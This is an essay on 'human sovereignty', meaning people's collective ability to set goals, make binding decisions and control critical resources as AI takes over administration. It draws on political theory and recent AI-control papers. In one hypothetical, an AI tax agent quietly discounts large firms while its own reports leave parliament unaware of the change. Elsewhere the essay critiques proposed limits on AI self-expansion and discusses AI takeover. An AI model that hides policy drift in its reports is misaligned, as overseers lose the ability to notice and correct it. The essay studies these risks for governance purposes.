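# Human sovereignty under advanced AI: setting collective goals, making binding decisions and controlling critical resources

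## What is sovereignty, and what is meant by human sovereignty?

Sovereignty is the highest authority to rule over a political community, today usually a state. Human sovereignty is a newer and looser term used by some writers on artificial intelligence (AI). Its working definition is the actual ability of people, acting together, to set goals, make binding decisions and control critical resources. The worry is that societies will hand so much of their research, administration and supply to AI systems that they can no longer direct their collective affairs, which could happen without any change in law or AI rebellion.

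### Supreme authority

The entry *Sovereignty* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard definition, "supreme authority within a territory". Authority is a right to command and a matching right to be obeyed, and it rests on a source that ruler and ruled both acknowledge, such as a constitution or a law of inheritance. A gang that makes shopkeepers pay has power over them but no authority. "Supreme" means that nobody else in the territory ranks higher, so a police chief has authority but is not sovereign. Because the authority is territorial, it covers everybody inside the borders, whatever their religion, kin or nation. Medieval Europe mostly lacked sovereignty in this sense. Popes, emperors, bishops and vassals all had some lawful authority, and it was rare for any one of them to outrank the rest.

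A sovereign can be a king, a junta, a party or a people ruling through a constitution. Sovereigns also differ in how absolute they are, meaning how many matters they have the last word on. Many members of the European Union, for example, decide on their own defence but share decisions about currency and trade with EU authorities. Every sovereign has an internal side, towards the people it rules, and an external side, towards outsiders, who are supposed not to interfere. The external side depends on outsiders recognising the sovereign.

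The French thinker Jean Bodin gave sovereignty its first full treatment in 1576, during a civil war between Calvinists and the Catholic monarchy. He thought that only an authority above all other human law could hold such a country together, though he believed that natural and divine law still bound it. Thomas Hobbes, who also wrote during a civil war, argued that this authority comes from a contract in which people transfer all their rights to the sovereign, whose commands are then the law. Jean-Jacques Rousseau agreed that the sovereign is supreme, but he thought the sovereign was the people as a body, ruling through their general will.

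Popular sovereignty, the principle that final political authority belongs to the people, developed from Rousseau's version. On this view, officials are ultimately accountable to the people (Ford, 1998, *Sovereignty*), and a government rules day to day on their behalf. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a people ruling through a body of law is the kind of sovereign that most commonly has legitimacy today.

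### Authority without control

People use the word "sovereignty" to mean several different things. The political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguished four of them in *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (2001).

| Meaning | What the state has | Authority or control? |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic | An accepted structure of rule at home, and the ability to regulate what people do there | Both |
| Interdependence | The ability to control what crosses its borders: goods, money, people, ideas, diseases | Control |
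| Westphalian | Freedom from any outside authority over its internal affairs | Mainly authority |
| International legal | Recognition by other states as a party fit to make treaties | Authority |

The third name comes from the Peace of Westphalia, the treaties that ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648. Krasner prefers "Vattelian" because the treaties had almost nothing to do with the rule against intervention, which the Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel worked out a century later.

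Here, authority means the recognised right to decide, and control means the power to put the decision into effect. One can exist without the other. During the 1990s, other states still recognised Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, as a state that could enter into agreements, but its government could not effectively regulate what happened in the country. Its authority at home was also weak, so the right it kept was the one that other states recognised. Eastern Europe during the Cold War is closer to the opposite case. The Soviet Union had no recognised right to rule those countries, which had international recognition of their own, but it deeply shaped their domestic institutions.

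Authority and control can also be split between people and machines. Suppose a benefits office always follows an AI system's recommendations. The official still has the legal authority to decide and still signs the decisions, but much of the control has moved to the AI system.

Krasner argues more broadly that states have never been as sovereign as the textbook model implies. "There has never been some golden age for sovereignty," he writes. By his account, every major peace treaty since 1648 has breached the model in some way. In the nineteenth century, committees of foreign bondholders regulated the finances of some Balkan states, and in the twentieth, the International Monetary Fund attached conditions to its loans. Some rulers accepted such arrangements because they expected to gain, and others because they were too weak to refuse. His evidence is more about states and outsiders than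 about peoples and their own governments, but the same caution applies to claims that AI is eroding human sovereignty. Anyone making them has to compare the present with what people actually controlled in the past, which was often not much, rather than with an ideal.

### Three capacities

Human sovereignty takes the people as its holder, as Rousseau did, and adds control to authority. It has three parts:

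- collective goal-setting, the process by which a society chooses its aims and can later change them;
- binding decisions, which settle a matter and take effect even against those who disagree;
- control of critical resources, the things a society cannot function without, such as energy, food, transport, communications, money, weapons and computing power.

Voters set a collective goal when they choose to stop burning coal and can drop that aim after the next election. A law that closes the coal plants is a binding decision if the owners who opposed it have to comply. Neither achieves anything unless the country can also call on critical resources, in this case replacement power, engineers and money. Any of the three can fail while the other two work. A country might have a reliable grid and plant owners who obey the law, but take its energy goals from a planning system whose reasoning nobody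 in the ministry can question. Or the voters and parliament might do their part, but the only company able to run the grid might refuse to.

The words "acting together" matter as much as the list. If a dictator had complete command of a country's machines, humans would in a sense remain in charge, but his people would have lost their sovereignty. The definition doesn't mention territory, so it can apply to a town or a group of nations as well as a state. Human sovereignty also differs from popular sovereignty, which is a principle about who holds the right to rule. A constitution can still state that all power comes from the people after they have lost the means to use it.

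*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition, in which control is the ability to set attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and then reliably achieve them. The requirement that goals not be a foregone conclusion is useful because a population's vote for what its automated economy would have done anyway doesn't show who is in control.

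### What human sovereignty is not

Most discussions of sovereignty in AI policy concern a country's independence from foreign suppliers rather than human sovereignty. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) reports that the chip maker Nvidia defines "sovereign AI" as a nation's capability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) applies Krasner's four meanings of sovereignty to these discussions and classes European projects such as EuroStack as attempts to regain interdependence sovereignty, or control over what crosses the border.

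Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, two researchers at the consultancy Accenture writing in a personal capacity, turn national AI sovereignty into a formula. They score a country from 0 to 1 on data (*D*), computing infrastructure (*C*), control over models (*M*) and the fit of AI systems with local languages and values (*N*), and take a weighted sum:

*S* = *w*₁*D* + *w*₂*C* + *w*₃*M* + *w*₄*N*

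The weights add up to 1 and stand for policy priorities. More spending on data, computing or norms raises the score for that item, with diminishing returns, while control over models depends partly on having data and computing together. The formula has no term for who chose the weights. A country could score close to 1 even if its citizens had no part in deciding what the data centres were for. Singh and Sengupta ask in their discussion whose values such systems embody and with how much democratic legitimacy, but they do not include this in the formula.

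Daniel Mügge found a real example of this gap in the European Union. His *EU AI sovereignty for whom, to what end, and to whose benefit?* (2024) examines the European Commission's AI strategy since 2018 and the negotiations over the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It distinguishes two projects, both called AI sovereignty. In one, European authorities and companies join forces against the United States and China. In the other, citizens gain power against large technology companies, including European ones. The documents gave the first much higher priority. Mügge's summary of the study, *What is the point of AI made in Europe* (2024), adds that the European Parliament had proposed amendments on matters such as environmental damage and help for people who lose out from digitalisation, but little of this reached the final law. *Rethinking EU Digital Policies* (Youngs, 2025) likewise concludes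 that the EU's pursuit of technological sovereignty has often sidelined democracy.

This evidence concerns stated priorities, and neither author measured whether Europeans have less influence than before. China is a better example of national capability being used against the governed. Srivastava and Bullock name its treatment of the Uyghurs as perhaps the clearest instance of a state using AI for censorship and surveillance, and argue that such tools make a population easier for the state to understand and therefore easier to govern. A government that builds its own surveillance systems both relies less on foreign suppliers and gains more control over the people it watches. The Uyghurs already had little say over policy in Beijing, so the main thing surveillance takes from them is probably the ability to organise at all.

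Some work on AI sovereignty includes the public. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a literature review, treats the ability of institutions to hear affected groups and to correct, redirect or refuse a technology as part of AI sovereignty. Understood that way, national AI sovereignty would be one component of human sovereignty. A country whose hospitals run on a foreign company's model, with no alternative, has a problem with both kinds of sovereignty.

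Data sovereignty is a narrower idea. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) reports a scheme from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI in which data sovereignty concerns jurisdiction over personal and government data. Personal sovereignty is about one individual's choices, and a person can be independent in a society that makes none of its own decisions.

Technical control of an AI system is also different from human sovereignty, but the two are easily confused because "loss of control" is the usual name for the danger. Chin and colleagues observe that most authors use the term to mean that people can no longer constrain the AI. They would rather ask whether people still control what they care about, such as a reliable supply of food. A developer may use a perfectly obedient model for purposes the public never agreed to. People can also lose control of the food supply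 because a logistics system that everybody relies on works badly, even if no machine takes control of it.

### An unsettled phrase

"Human sovereignty" has no settled meaning, and the people who use the term do not seem to be working from a common source. Shu and Wei give the most formal account in their preprint *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026). For every decision-maker, human or machine, they multiply how many decisions it makes, how large their effects are, how widely they spread, and what share of them takes effect without any outsider being able to substantively reverse them. The decision-maker with the highest product is the effective sovereign. To keep humans sovereign, they propose that AI should have no authority over irreversible decisions, no direct control of critical resources and no power to expand its own permissions without outside approval.

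This theory covers control but not authority, so an unelected ministry with good internal review would pass the test. The proof that the three limits keep humans in charge is also weaker than it looks. It holds within the areas that the limits already reserve for humans, but does little to address an AI system that makes millions of small, reversible decisions that nobody reverses.

Jordan (2026), in *Human Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a paper from a policy institute in Washington, treats human sovereignty as a matter of authority. Jordan argues that consequential decisions should stay "legible, reviewable, and ultimately accountable to human decision-makers", and that people need to keep the mental skills to review them. Civilization Emerging's *Advancing Human Sovereignty* uses the same term for a quality of good choice-making, "the product of sentience, intelligence, and agency", which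 has no obvious connection with government.

The working definition includes binding decisions, as the first two accounts do, and critical resources, as Shu and Wei do. It gives more weight than any of them to where the goals come from. A human board could authorise every irreversible act, with full records and competent reviewers, and still be approving goals that a machine had drawn up.

### Who decides for humanity?

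None of these definitions resolves a difficulty with the word "human". A state has a parliament, or at least a ruler, that can declare what the state has decided, but humanity has no equivalent. Chin and colleagues describe humanity as having "no defined locus of authority" and no explicit objectives; its goals emerge from markets, culture and the separate choices of billions of people. They do find some partial mechanisms for making collective decisions. The United Nations set the Millennium Development Goals and later the Sustainable Development Goals, arguably on behalf of everyone, and much of the world agreed to the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. But these are agreements among states, and a treaty does not bind a state that stays out of it.

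Some critics conclude that people have no control over the world to lose, because there is no "we" who decides what to do. Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, accepts the premise but rejects the conclusion. It argues that humans collectively still have "primacy", meaning that no other species seriously competes with them for control over resources.

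That seems right, but primacy is much less than sovereignty. Billions of people with conflicting aims can dominate a planet without ever choosing anything together. Humanity as a whole controls plenty of resources through its various parts, but it has little ability to set common goals and can hardly make a decision that binds everyone. These three capacities are much better developed in peoples with their own institutions, in nations, provinces and cities, and AI could weaken them mostly at those levels. The losses need not come all at once or at the same level. A city might become unable to run its water system without a particular AI provider while the national parliament still worked as well as ever.

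## Can a people hand over the work of government and stay sovereign?

Every modern democracy leaves most of the daily work of ruling to politicians and civil servants, and people still describe the voters as sovereign. The usual justification distinguishes the sovereign, which holds final authority, from the government, which acts on its behalf. This argument is more than 400 years old, and some of the doubts about it are nearly as old. If the distinction holds, a people could hand over a great deal of work, perhaps even to AI systems that collected its taxes and ran its power grid, and remain sovereign.

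### Bodin's distinction

Richard Tuck's *The Sleeping Sovereign* traces the distinction between sovereignty and government to a book that Jean Bodin published in 1566, ten years before his main work on sovereignty. In the second part of the later work, *Of the Different Kinds of Commonwealth*, Bodin classifies states only by who holds sovereignty: one person, a minority or the people as a whole. He treats the form of government as a separate matter, calling it "merely the machinery of policing the state". A king who gives offices to people of any birth or fortune governs democratically, and one who reserves them for nobles governs aristocratically, but both countries are monarchies.

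Bodin thought that officials hold their power in trust. If a people kept only the power to make laws and appoint officials, all the other powers would still belong to them, and they could dismiss the officials who used those powers. His main example was Rome, which earlier writers had described as a mixture of monarchy (the consuls), aristocracy (the Senate) and democracy (the popular assemblies). Bodin replied that the consuls could not make law, declare war or spend any public money, and that the Senate's decisions had no force until the people confirmed them or the tribunes agreed. He concluded that Rome was a democracy with powerful officials, except during the two years when ten commissioners, the decemvirs, ruled while they revised the laws.

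### Hobbes's sleeping monarch

Bodin's account leaves open how much a people must keep to remain the owner of what it has lent. Hobbes's answer in *De Cive* (1642) was that a people exists as a people only while it has a known time and place for its next meeting. Unlike a king, who can act at any moment, a people can act only when it meets and votes. If the citizens go home without fixing another meeting, they become a "dissolute multitude", which can neither act nor hold rights. The meetings must also be close enough together that no danger can overtake the city in between, or the citizens must leave somebody in charge until the next one.

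Hobbes then imagines that the people put one man in charge for life. Whether they remain sovereign depends on what they arranged before dispersing, and he compares each possible arrangement to a monarch who goes to bed.

| What the citizens arranged | The monarch in the same position | Who is sovereign |
|---|---|---|
| No further meeting, even after the ruler's death | A king without an heir who hands over his authority until he wakes, and never wakes | The ruler, who may also choose his successor |
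| A meeting at a fixed time and place after the ruler's death | A king who leaves the administration to someone else while he sleeps, and takes it back on waking | The people |
| Fixed meetings during the ruler's lifetime | A king who stays awake and can recall his deputy whenever he likes | The people |
| Meetings only when the ruler calls them | A king who cannot wake unless his deputy consents | The ruler |

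If the citizens have arranged to meet after the ruler's death, they need no new agreement to get their power back, because they only gave him the use of it. If they also meet during his lifetime, he is merely their chief officer, and they can remove him early or limit his power. The Romans limited the dictator Quintus Fabius Maximus by giving his second-in-command, Minucius, equal power.

For Hobbes, the people also lose their sovereignty if only the ruler can call a meeting, though this arrangement seems milder. They cease to exist as a collective body as soon as they leave. Even if the ruler has promised to summon them, the promise does not bind him, because there is no longer anybody to whom he owes it.

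In this scheme, whether the people stay sovereign depends little on how much power they delegate, since the ruler could have the same powers in all four arrangements. Between the people's meetings, Hobbes writes, "the Acts of commanding ceases, the Power remaines", provided that they can meet again without anyone's permission.

Hobbes did not mean this as an argument for democracy. The political philosopher Sandra Leonie Field points out in *Hobbesian Origins and Hobbesian Criticisms of the Constituent Power Tradition* (2025) that for Hobbes the will of the people is an artificial construction. It need not match what individuals think, and even a king can voice it. She regards him as a hostile critic of the later idea that the people make their own constitution, although that idea descends partly from *De Cive*.

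### Rousseau's assemblies

Rousseau used the distinction to defend democracy. Tuck quotes his complaint of 1764 that earlier writers on democratic constitutions had not "sufficiently distinguished the Sovereign from the Government". The citizens of ancient republics had met almost continuously to deal with policy. Rousseau told his fellow Genevans that they could not do the same, because they were merchants and artisans with work to do. They could still vote on the fundamental laws and leave the rest, including decisions to go to war, to a government. He preferred that government to be an aristocracy.

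Tuck sees this as the origin of modern democracy, in which the people approve a constitution by vote and elected assemblies pass ordinary laws. This arrangement also made democracy possible in large countries, because citizens can vote without gathering in one place to debate. In *The People Reconsidered*, a review of Tuck's book, Huq describes an early attempt in Massachusetts in 1778, when voters rejected a draft constitution by almost five to one.

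Rousseau expected the government to overstep its role. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he argued that the more force a government needs to control a growing population, the more force the sovereign needs to control the government. In the chapters on *How the Sovereign Authority Maintains Itself*, he therefore required regular assemblies of the people that need no summons and that nobody can cancel or postpone. He held that the people should assemble more often the stronger the government is, and that the government has no authority while they are assembled.

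In *How to Check the Usurpations of Government*, Rousseau proposes that each assembly open with two separate votes, one on whether to keep the present form of government and one on whether to leave the administration to those now in charge. He expected rulers to obstruct these meetings, as the decemvirs had when they forbade the Roman assemblies to convene. A government could also ban gatherings in the name of public order and then treat the resulting silence as consent. He thought that every government sooner or later takes over the sovereign's authority, and he claimed only that regular assemblies would "prevent or postpone" this.

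### A sovereign in name only

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius had already rejected the whole distinction in the early seventeenth century. Huq quotes his principle that "those Powers, which have the same Effects, should be called the same Name". This is a serious problem for Hobbes, who says that a people under a ruler for life is still sovereign if it will meet after his death, but no longer exists if it will not. For perhaps forty years, nobody living under such a ruler could tell which case they were in.

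A people might still have power over a government that it normally leaves alone, because a power can exist without being used. Justin Steinberg gives an example in *On Sandra Leonie Field*, an online colloquium about Field's book *Potentia*. A driver using cruise control isn't touching the pedals, but she still has power over the car because she could brake if she disliked the speed.

Field accepts the point about the driver but doesn't think it applies to a sovereign. She separates authorised power (*potestas* in Hobbes's Latin) from concrete power (*potentia*), which is roughly the difference between authority and control. We credit the driver with the power to brake because we expect the brake to work. A sovereign's power depends on the obedience of other people, who deal with the government every day and with the sovereign hardly ever. If the sovereign wakes and gives an order that the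 government dislikes, some officials and subjects may side with the government, and they are already organised to do so. The country could then slide towards civil war. Or the sovereign might foresee this and avoid asking controversial questions, which would keep the peace but would hardly show that it was in charge.

Field also has a textual argument. The sleeping sovereign appears in *De Cive* but not in *Leviathan*, which Hobbes published nine years later. In *A Puzzle for Hobbes's Conception of Political Unity* (2020), she says Tuck would attribute the omission to political prudence, but she thinks Hobbes dropped the idea because he had come to see power as existing in people's everyday dealings with each other. Steinberg doubts that this change is enough to explain the omission. But the conceptual argument doesn't depend on whether Hobbes agreed with it.

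The legal scholar Martin Loughlin, who reviewed Tuck's book in the London Review of Books in 2016, accepts the distinction between sovereignty and government but thinks Tuck confuses the sovereign with sovereignty. In Loughlin's view, sovereignty is the authority of the whole relationship between a people and its institutions, so it is always in use, even when no one is voting on a constitution. The image of a sleeping sovereign obscures this. Loughlin asks what maintains the sovereign's will while it is dormant, and whether the constitution runs by itself or representative democracy is an aristocracy in disguise.

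This view makes delegation easier to defend in one respect. Loughlin argues that Britain did not impair its sovereignty by sharing law-making with the European Union, since making laws is part of government. But he says it would make no sense to speak of sovereignty if the arrangement became so fixed that the British no longer felt they had the authority to leave. His account, too, depends on a people being able to take its powers back.

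Just before the referendum on EU membership, Loughlin denied that the vote would be a case of the sovereign waking, because the government had called it at a time of its own choosing to manage a quarrel in its own party. That is close to the arrangement Hobbes thought fatal to a people's sovereignty. Yet the voters went against the government's advice, and Britain left in January 2020. So a people can sometimes get its way even when its rulers decide when to consult it, and a government can carry out a decision it opposed. Field identifies a risk but does not try to measure how often it comes true.

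The United States is a harder case for Hobbes's test. Huq infers from Tuck's history that the American people exercised their sovereignty once, when they adopted the Constitution, and that under Article V they cannot amend it without the consent of Congress or the states. By the standard of *De Cive*, they have dissolved themselves. Some American scholars avoid this result by arguing that the people keep an unwritten right to amend, but Tuck thinks the founders' generation did not see it that way. Most people would say Americans still have considerable control over their government through elections, which suggests that the formal right to meet is a weaker test of sovereignty than Hobbes supposed.

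### What waking requires

To take power back, a people has to notice that something is wrong, assemble to decide what to do, and have its decision obeyed.

Hobbes says almost nothing about how the people would notice what their government is doing, because in his scheme they assemble on a set date. But once assembled, they can't answer Rousseau's two questions sensibly unless they know how the government has behaved. Rousseau told the Genevans that since they could not watch their government constantly, it should be designed so that they could easily see intrigues and abuses.

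Hobbes and Rousseau worked out the requirement to assemble more fully than the other requirements. A modern people assembles mainly through elections, referendums and sittings of parliament. It must be able to do so without the consent of whoever holds the delegated power, and must be free to raise awkward questions when it does.

Field's objection applies to whether an assembly is obeyed, and Rousseau's own account of action provides a basis for it. He writes that every free action needs both a will and the power to carry it out, so a paralytic who wills to run stays where he is. An assembly can supply the will, but the power has to come from officials, soldiers, employers and taxpayers who act on what it decides.

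Constitutions protect a people's right to assemble better than its ability to notice what the government is doing or to have its decisions obeyed. The right to assemble is mostly a matter of authority, so a constitution can state it explicitly, and a government that cancels an election does so in public. Noticing and being obeyed are mostly matters of control, and they depend on auditors, journalists, trained staff and habits that can disappear without any change in the law.

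### A parliament and its tax system

Suppose a parliament hands tax administration to an AI system. The system assesses every return, chooses whom to investigate, settles disputes and collects debts. The parliament still sets the rates and appoints the head of the tax authority, and it can repeal the arrangement by a simple majority. The parliament is only the voters' delegate, but if it can't direct the tax system, the voters can't direct the system through it. In Hobbes's terms, the parliament looks like the king who stays awake and can recall his deputy whenever he likes.

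A people that hands over the work of government could first lose the ability to notice when policy changes. Chai and Railton explain in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025) that AI agents are attractive because people can give them a goal and some constraints and let them work out the means, which also reduces human oversight. Suppose a government tells an agent to collect as much tax revenue as possible each month. The agent might learn to offer large companies a discount, because they can drag out a dispute for years, and to pursue small traders for the full amount. Revenue would meet the forecast. If parliament relied mainly on reports the agent wrote, its members might never learn that the tax policy was no longer the one they had voted for.

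Independent auditors would help, but perhaps not enough. Say there are ten million tax returns a year, a fault affects one in ten thousand of them, and the auditors recheck a random thousand by hand. About a thousand taxpayers would get a wrong bill, and the auditors would have about a one in ten chance of finding any of them. A second AI system could recheck all ten million, which no human office could do, so automation might also make faults easier to notice. The parliament would then need a way to know that the second system didn't share the faults of the first.

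The parliament's ability to assemble is the least likely to fail. It would sit on its usual days, elections would take place on time, and nothing about the tax system would prevent a debate. A narrower danger is a rule that no change could go to a vote until the ministry had certified that revenue would continue without interruption. If only the system could produce that certificate, the parliament would in practice need the consent of the system, its own deputy, to act on that subject.

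Suppose the parliament does discover the discounts and passes a law to end them, and the head of the tax authority signs the order. If the officials who once assessed large companies have left, only the system can turn the new law into thousands of individual tax bills. Companies pay the amount on their bills, so if the bills don't change, or change wrongly, they won't pay what the law requires. This could happen even if the system never refused an order and had no goals of its own. Field worried that habits of obedience grow up around the government, and here they would have grown up around the billing system. Members of parliament might also stop proposing taxes that they had heard the system couldn't handle, which would be the appeasement Field described, directed at software instead of a hostile government.

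### Ministers without successors

Much of this could happen with human tax officials, who can also hide what they do and ignore instructions. But the older theories assume that somebody can replace those officials. Hobbes's sleeping king can rule in person when he wakes. The people of a large country have never been able to do that, so for them taking power back has nearly always meant giving it to other officials. When the Romans wanted to limit Fabius, for example, they could give power to Minucius. Rousseau remarks that a state is no more obliged to leave civil authority with its rulers than to leave military authority with its generals, which is true as long as other people could do those jobs.

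A people can replace its human ministers from its own population, which includes their rivals, their retired predecessors and the students who will succeed them, and an opposition party can take over the whole government. An AI system may have no such substitute. A parliament that wanted to stop using an AI system to assess taxes would need either thousands of trained assessors, who would be hard to find if nobody had done the work for a generation, or another AI system that could take over the records and apply the same tax law. A second system might well exist, and switching to it would then be no harder than changing a large supplier, but the problem would be much worse if that system came from the same developer or shared the same faults. Keeping people in practice would preserve a human alternative, but it would cost money every year and look wasteful while the AI system worked well.

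A people that wants to rule needs someone or something else that could take over the work of government. Without a substitute, the parliament could meet on the proper day, fully informed, and vote on Rousseau's second question, whether to leave the administration of its tax system in its current hands. But the only alternative would be to stop collecting taxes.

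## What must a society be able to do to govern itself?

A society that cannot replace its tax system has lost one of the things it needs to govern itself. It needs many others, and a useful test has to reduce them to a list that somebody could check. Chin and colleagues, who define control by the setting and achieving of goals, provide most of one. They think it takes four things:

- the ability to set goals and change them;
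- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough possible responses to deal with what the world does;
- parts that work towards the goals of the whole.

The ideas come mainly from cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves.

Control in this sense is always partial, and it is always somebody's control over something. A delivery company can control whether parcels arrive without controlling how each driver takes a corner. So "are humans in control?" has no single answer. It is more useful to ask whether a particular group could reliably achieve a particular goal, such as safe tap water, with the means available to it.

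A society could meet the definition by giving up every goal that its automated systems did not already serve. Chin and colleagues partly prevent this by excluding goals that are a foregone conclusion, but a goal can take some effort and still be very modest. A fair check would also cover goals that the society used to be able to reach, or that many of its members still want.

### Setting goals and changing them

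A parliament that cannot meet, or cannot reach a majority on anything, sets no goals. More often, a parliament deadlocks on one subject and works normally on the rest, so it loses control only over that subject.

People also need to be able to change a goal after they have set it, because dropping a minor goal often lets them keep a more important one. Chin and colleagues give the example of a tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport. He can save his holiday by changing his route or booking a later flight, but will lose it if he insists on the original route.

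AI can make goals harder to change. An organisation that has bought an AI system built around certain aims may find that replacing it costs too much, or that nobody can alter what it does. Suppose a region's AI system assigns children to schools to keep journeys short, and voters later decide they want schools to mix rich and poor pupils. If the system cannot take on the new aim and the officials who used to assign places have left, the region will still be assigning places to keep journeys short.

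### Sensing, deciding and intervening

To reach a goal, people have to find out what is happening, decide what to do, act, and then check what changed. Humanity has done this on a global scale at least once. Scientists found that the ozone layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and after the ban took effect, the layer slowly began to recover.

Any step can fail. A bus company that uses data from its timetable app to decide which routes to cut might cut the ones elderly people rely on, because few elderly people have the app. The data would be accurate but would leave those passengers out. Decisions fail when the people making them poorly understand how the world will react, or have so little time and so many options that they choose nothing. And a doctor who prescribes the right antibiotic can still lose control of an infection if the drug arrives late.

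A people that wants to take power back from its government has to notice a problem, assemble and be obeyed. This is much like a feedback loop in cybernetics, which also has to keep running. A society that checks an automated system only once, when it buys it, will miss problems that develop later.

### Enough possible responses

The cyberneticist Ross Ashby argued in 1956 that a regulator's responses must be at least as varied as the disturbances it faces, a principle known as the law of requisite variety. A heating system that copes with an ordinary winter will fail in a blizzard if it cannot produce enough heat, however good its thermostat is. Volume can also overwhelm a system that handles each case well, as when an office that can easily answer one request for information receives a thousand on the same day.

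Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do (its intrinsic variety) from what it will actually do (its effective variety). One of their examples is the Swiss air force, which in 2014 flew only during business hours. Switzerland had aircraft and pilots, but they were unavailable for most of the week, so when an incident happened outside business hours, it had to call on the French and the Italians.

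AI often adds to the ways a society can respond to problems, but it can also replace a wide range of responses with a narrower, faster one. The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it cut its workforce. The assistants answered routine questions quickly, but service got worse, particularly in unusual cases. The company later admitted it had gone too far and began hiring again.

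This condition is hard to check because nobody can list every disturbance in advance. Assessors can only test whether a society could cope with particular shocks, such as a drought, a cyberattack or the failure of the AI system itself. A society that passes might still fail to cope with a shock that nobody thought of.

### Parts that work for the whole

The parts of an organisation have goals of their own, so the organisation can fail even when each part achieves its own goals. If a lorry driver steals his cargo, he still controls the lorry, but the delivery company has lost control of its deliveries. A company that pays drivers a bonus for every parcel they scan at the right address might find that some of them scan the parcel and keep it. Two managers can also work against each other if one is cutting staff to save money while the other is hiring to raise output.

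The rules that keep the parts aligned also limit what they can do, so more alignment isn't always better. An official with no discretion will never depart from policy, but will be useless in a situation that policymakers did not foresee. Chin and colleagues see this trade-off in most organisations.

In politics, it also matters who aligns whom. Voters keep a government in line by threatening to remove it, but a government can also keep the people in line, for instance by restricting what they may say. That might make the state very good at reaching its goals, but human sovereignty requires the government to serve the people's goals. A country could therefore become less sovereign even as it becomes better coordinated.

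### Losing control when no AI gains it

People can lose control without a machine gaining it. For example, AI has made fake evidence easy to generate, but courts find it hard to check. If enough of it arrives, judges will find it harder to reach correct verdicts, even though no AI system has gained or sought power over the court. In the terms of Ashby's law, the court faces more disturbances but has no more ways to respond to them.

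So looking only for machines that seek or hold power would miss some of the danger. But this also makes "loss of control" a very broad term. Chin and colleagues accept that people lose control whenever they miss a train, and governments whenever they lose an election. One could fairly object that such a broad concept is of little help in thinking about the future of self-government. They answer that severity depends on which goal people have lost and whether they can recover. That seems right, though it leaves most of the judgment to whoever applies the framework.

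### Conditions that can be checked

The four conditions concern control but not authority, so an efficient military junta could meet them by setting goals, watching the country closely, responding to every emergency and keeping its officers loyal. *Self-governing systems* (2025), a paper on mixed groups of people and AI agents, helps fill this gap. It defines self-governance as a group choosing, changing, applying and enforcing its own rules, and it requires that people's consent to those rules be legitimate, informed and revocable. Its requirements also include procedures for changing the rules, a reliable record of who breaks them, and a right of appeal.

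With that addition, the three capacities that make up human sovereignty become conditions that somebody could check for a given AI system.

| Capacity | What has to be true | A question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Collective goal-setting | People can agree on an attainable goal and later replace it | Could they give the system a different aim, at a price they would pay? |
| Binding decisions | People have their own information, can decide on the basis of it, and can rely on others to carry the decision out | If they ordered something the system would not have done anyway, would the result change? |
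| Control of critical resources | People have enough responses for the shocks they expect, including the loss of the system | What could they still supply if it stopped tonight? |
| All three, as a matter of authority | Those who live under the arrangement have agreed to it and can withdraw | Who could end the arrangement, and whose permission would they need? |

The matching is approximate. Chin and colleagues point out that their conditions overlap, so people can often describe the same failure as a bad decision, a goal that nobody changed or a part working against the whole. The overlap doesn't matter much for a check, as long as the failure shows up under at least one condition.

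### Would three fixed limits be enough?

Checking all this for every important system would be laborious. Shu and Wei offer a simpler approach based on their three limits on irreversible decisions, critical resources and self-expansion. According to their theorem, if AI systems respect all three, people stay in charge because the "control mass" of any AI system stays below that of the leading human institution. Control mass, their measure of who is effectively sovereign, is roughly the number of decisions that take effect without substantive reversal from outside, weighted by impact and spread.

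The theorem does not hold up well. The limit on self-expansion restricts only how fast an AI system's powers may grow without approval. If *S* measures those powers and *ε* is the permitted rate, the limit guarantees only that

*S*(*t*) ≤ *S*(0) + *εt*

and the right-hand side keeps rising for as long as *ε* is above zero. A system that may add one new connection a month without asking will have added 120 after ten years. Reviewers could step in before then, since Shu and Wei want outsiders to set and review the rate, but in that case the reviewers provide the safety and the inequality does not.

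The proof also gives no lower bound on the human institution's control mass. Suppose the limits keep an AI system's control mass below 100 and the leading human institution has 500. If that institution gradually stops making most of its decisions and falls to 50, the AI system can exceed it without breaking any of the limits. The theorem also compares AI systems with the human institution one at a time, so a thousand of them could together far exceed it even if each stayed below it.

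A third problem lies in the word "substantive". Suppose an official has to approve every irreversible decision but approves whatever the AI system recommends. Under Shu and Wei's definition, the system has authority over these decisions even though it formally has none, because nobody substantively reverses them, and so the theorem no longer applies. Shu and Wei warn that people who merely ratify a machine's proposals under time pressure have not kept their sovereignty. But their proof does not cover the hard part, which is finding out whether human approval means anything.

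The paper is an unreviewed preprint of uneven quality. The proof is a single paragraph of prose, nobody has a unit for the impact of a decision, and the section on the limits begins with a stray reference to "the uploaded source text". But Shu and Wei usefully show, with simple probability, that rare errors add up. If each of a million independent decisions has a one-in-a-million chance of causing irreversible harm, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. That is a good reason to treat irreversible decisions separately, whether or not the theorem is true.

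### What people would lose

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales asks what it would mean for people to lose power and distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. Each corresponds roughly to one of the three capacities.

Domination is the illegitimate power to get others to do what they otherwise would not. A basketball coach has power over the team but doesn't dominate it, because the players consent and the coach works for their benefit. Domination mainly removes people's capacity to make binding decisions, because someone else makes the decisions that bind them.

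Bales uses "incapacitation" to mean losing the power to build a good life, including the ability to get food and shelter and to form social connections. This is most similar to losing control of critical resources. But a population could lose control over where its food and homes come from and still have plenty of both, in which case it would not be incapacitated in this sense.

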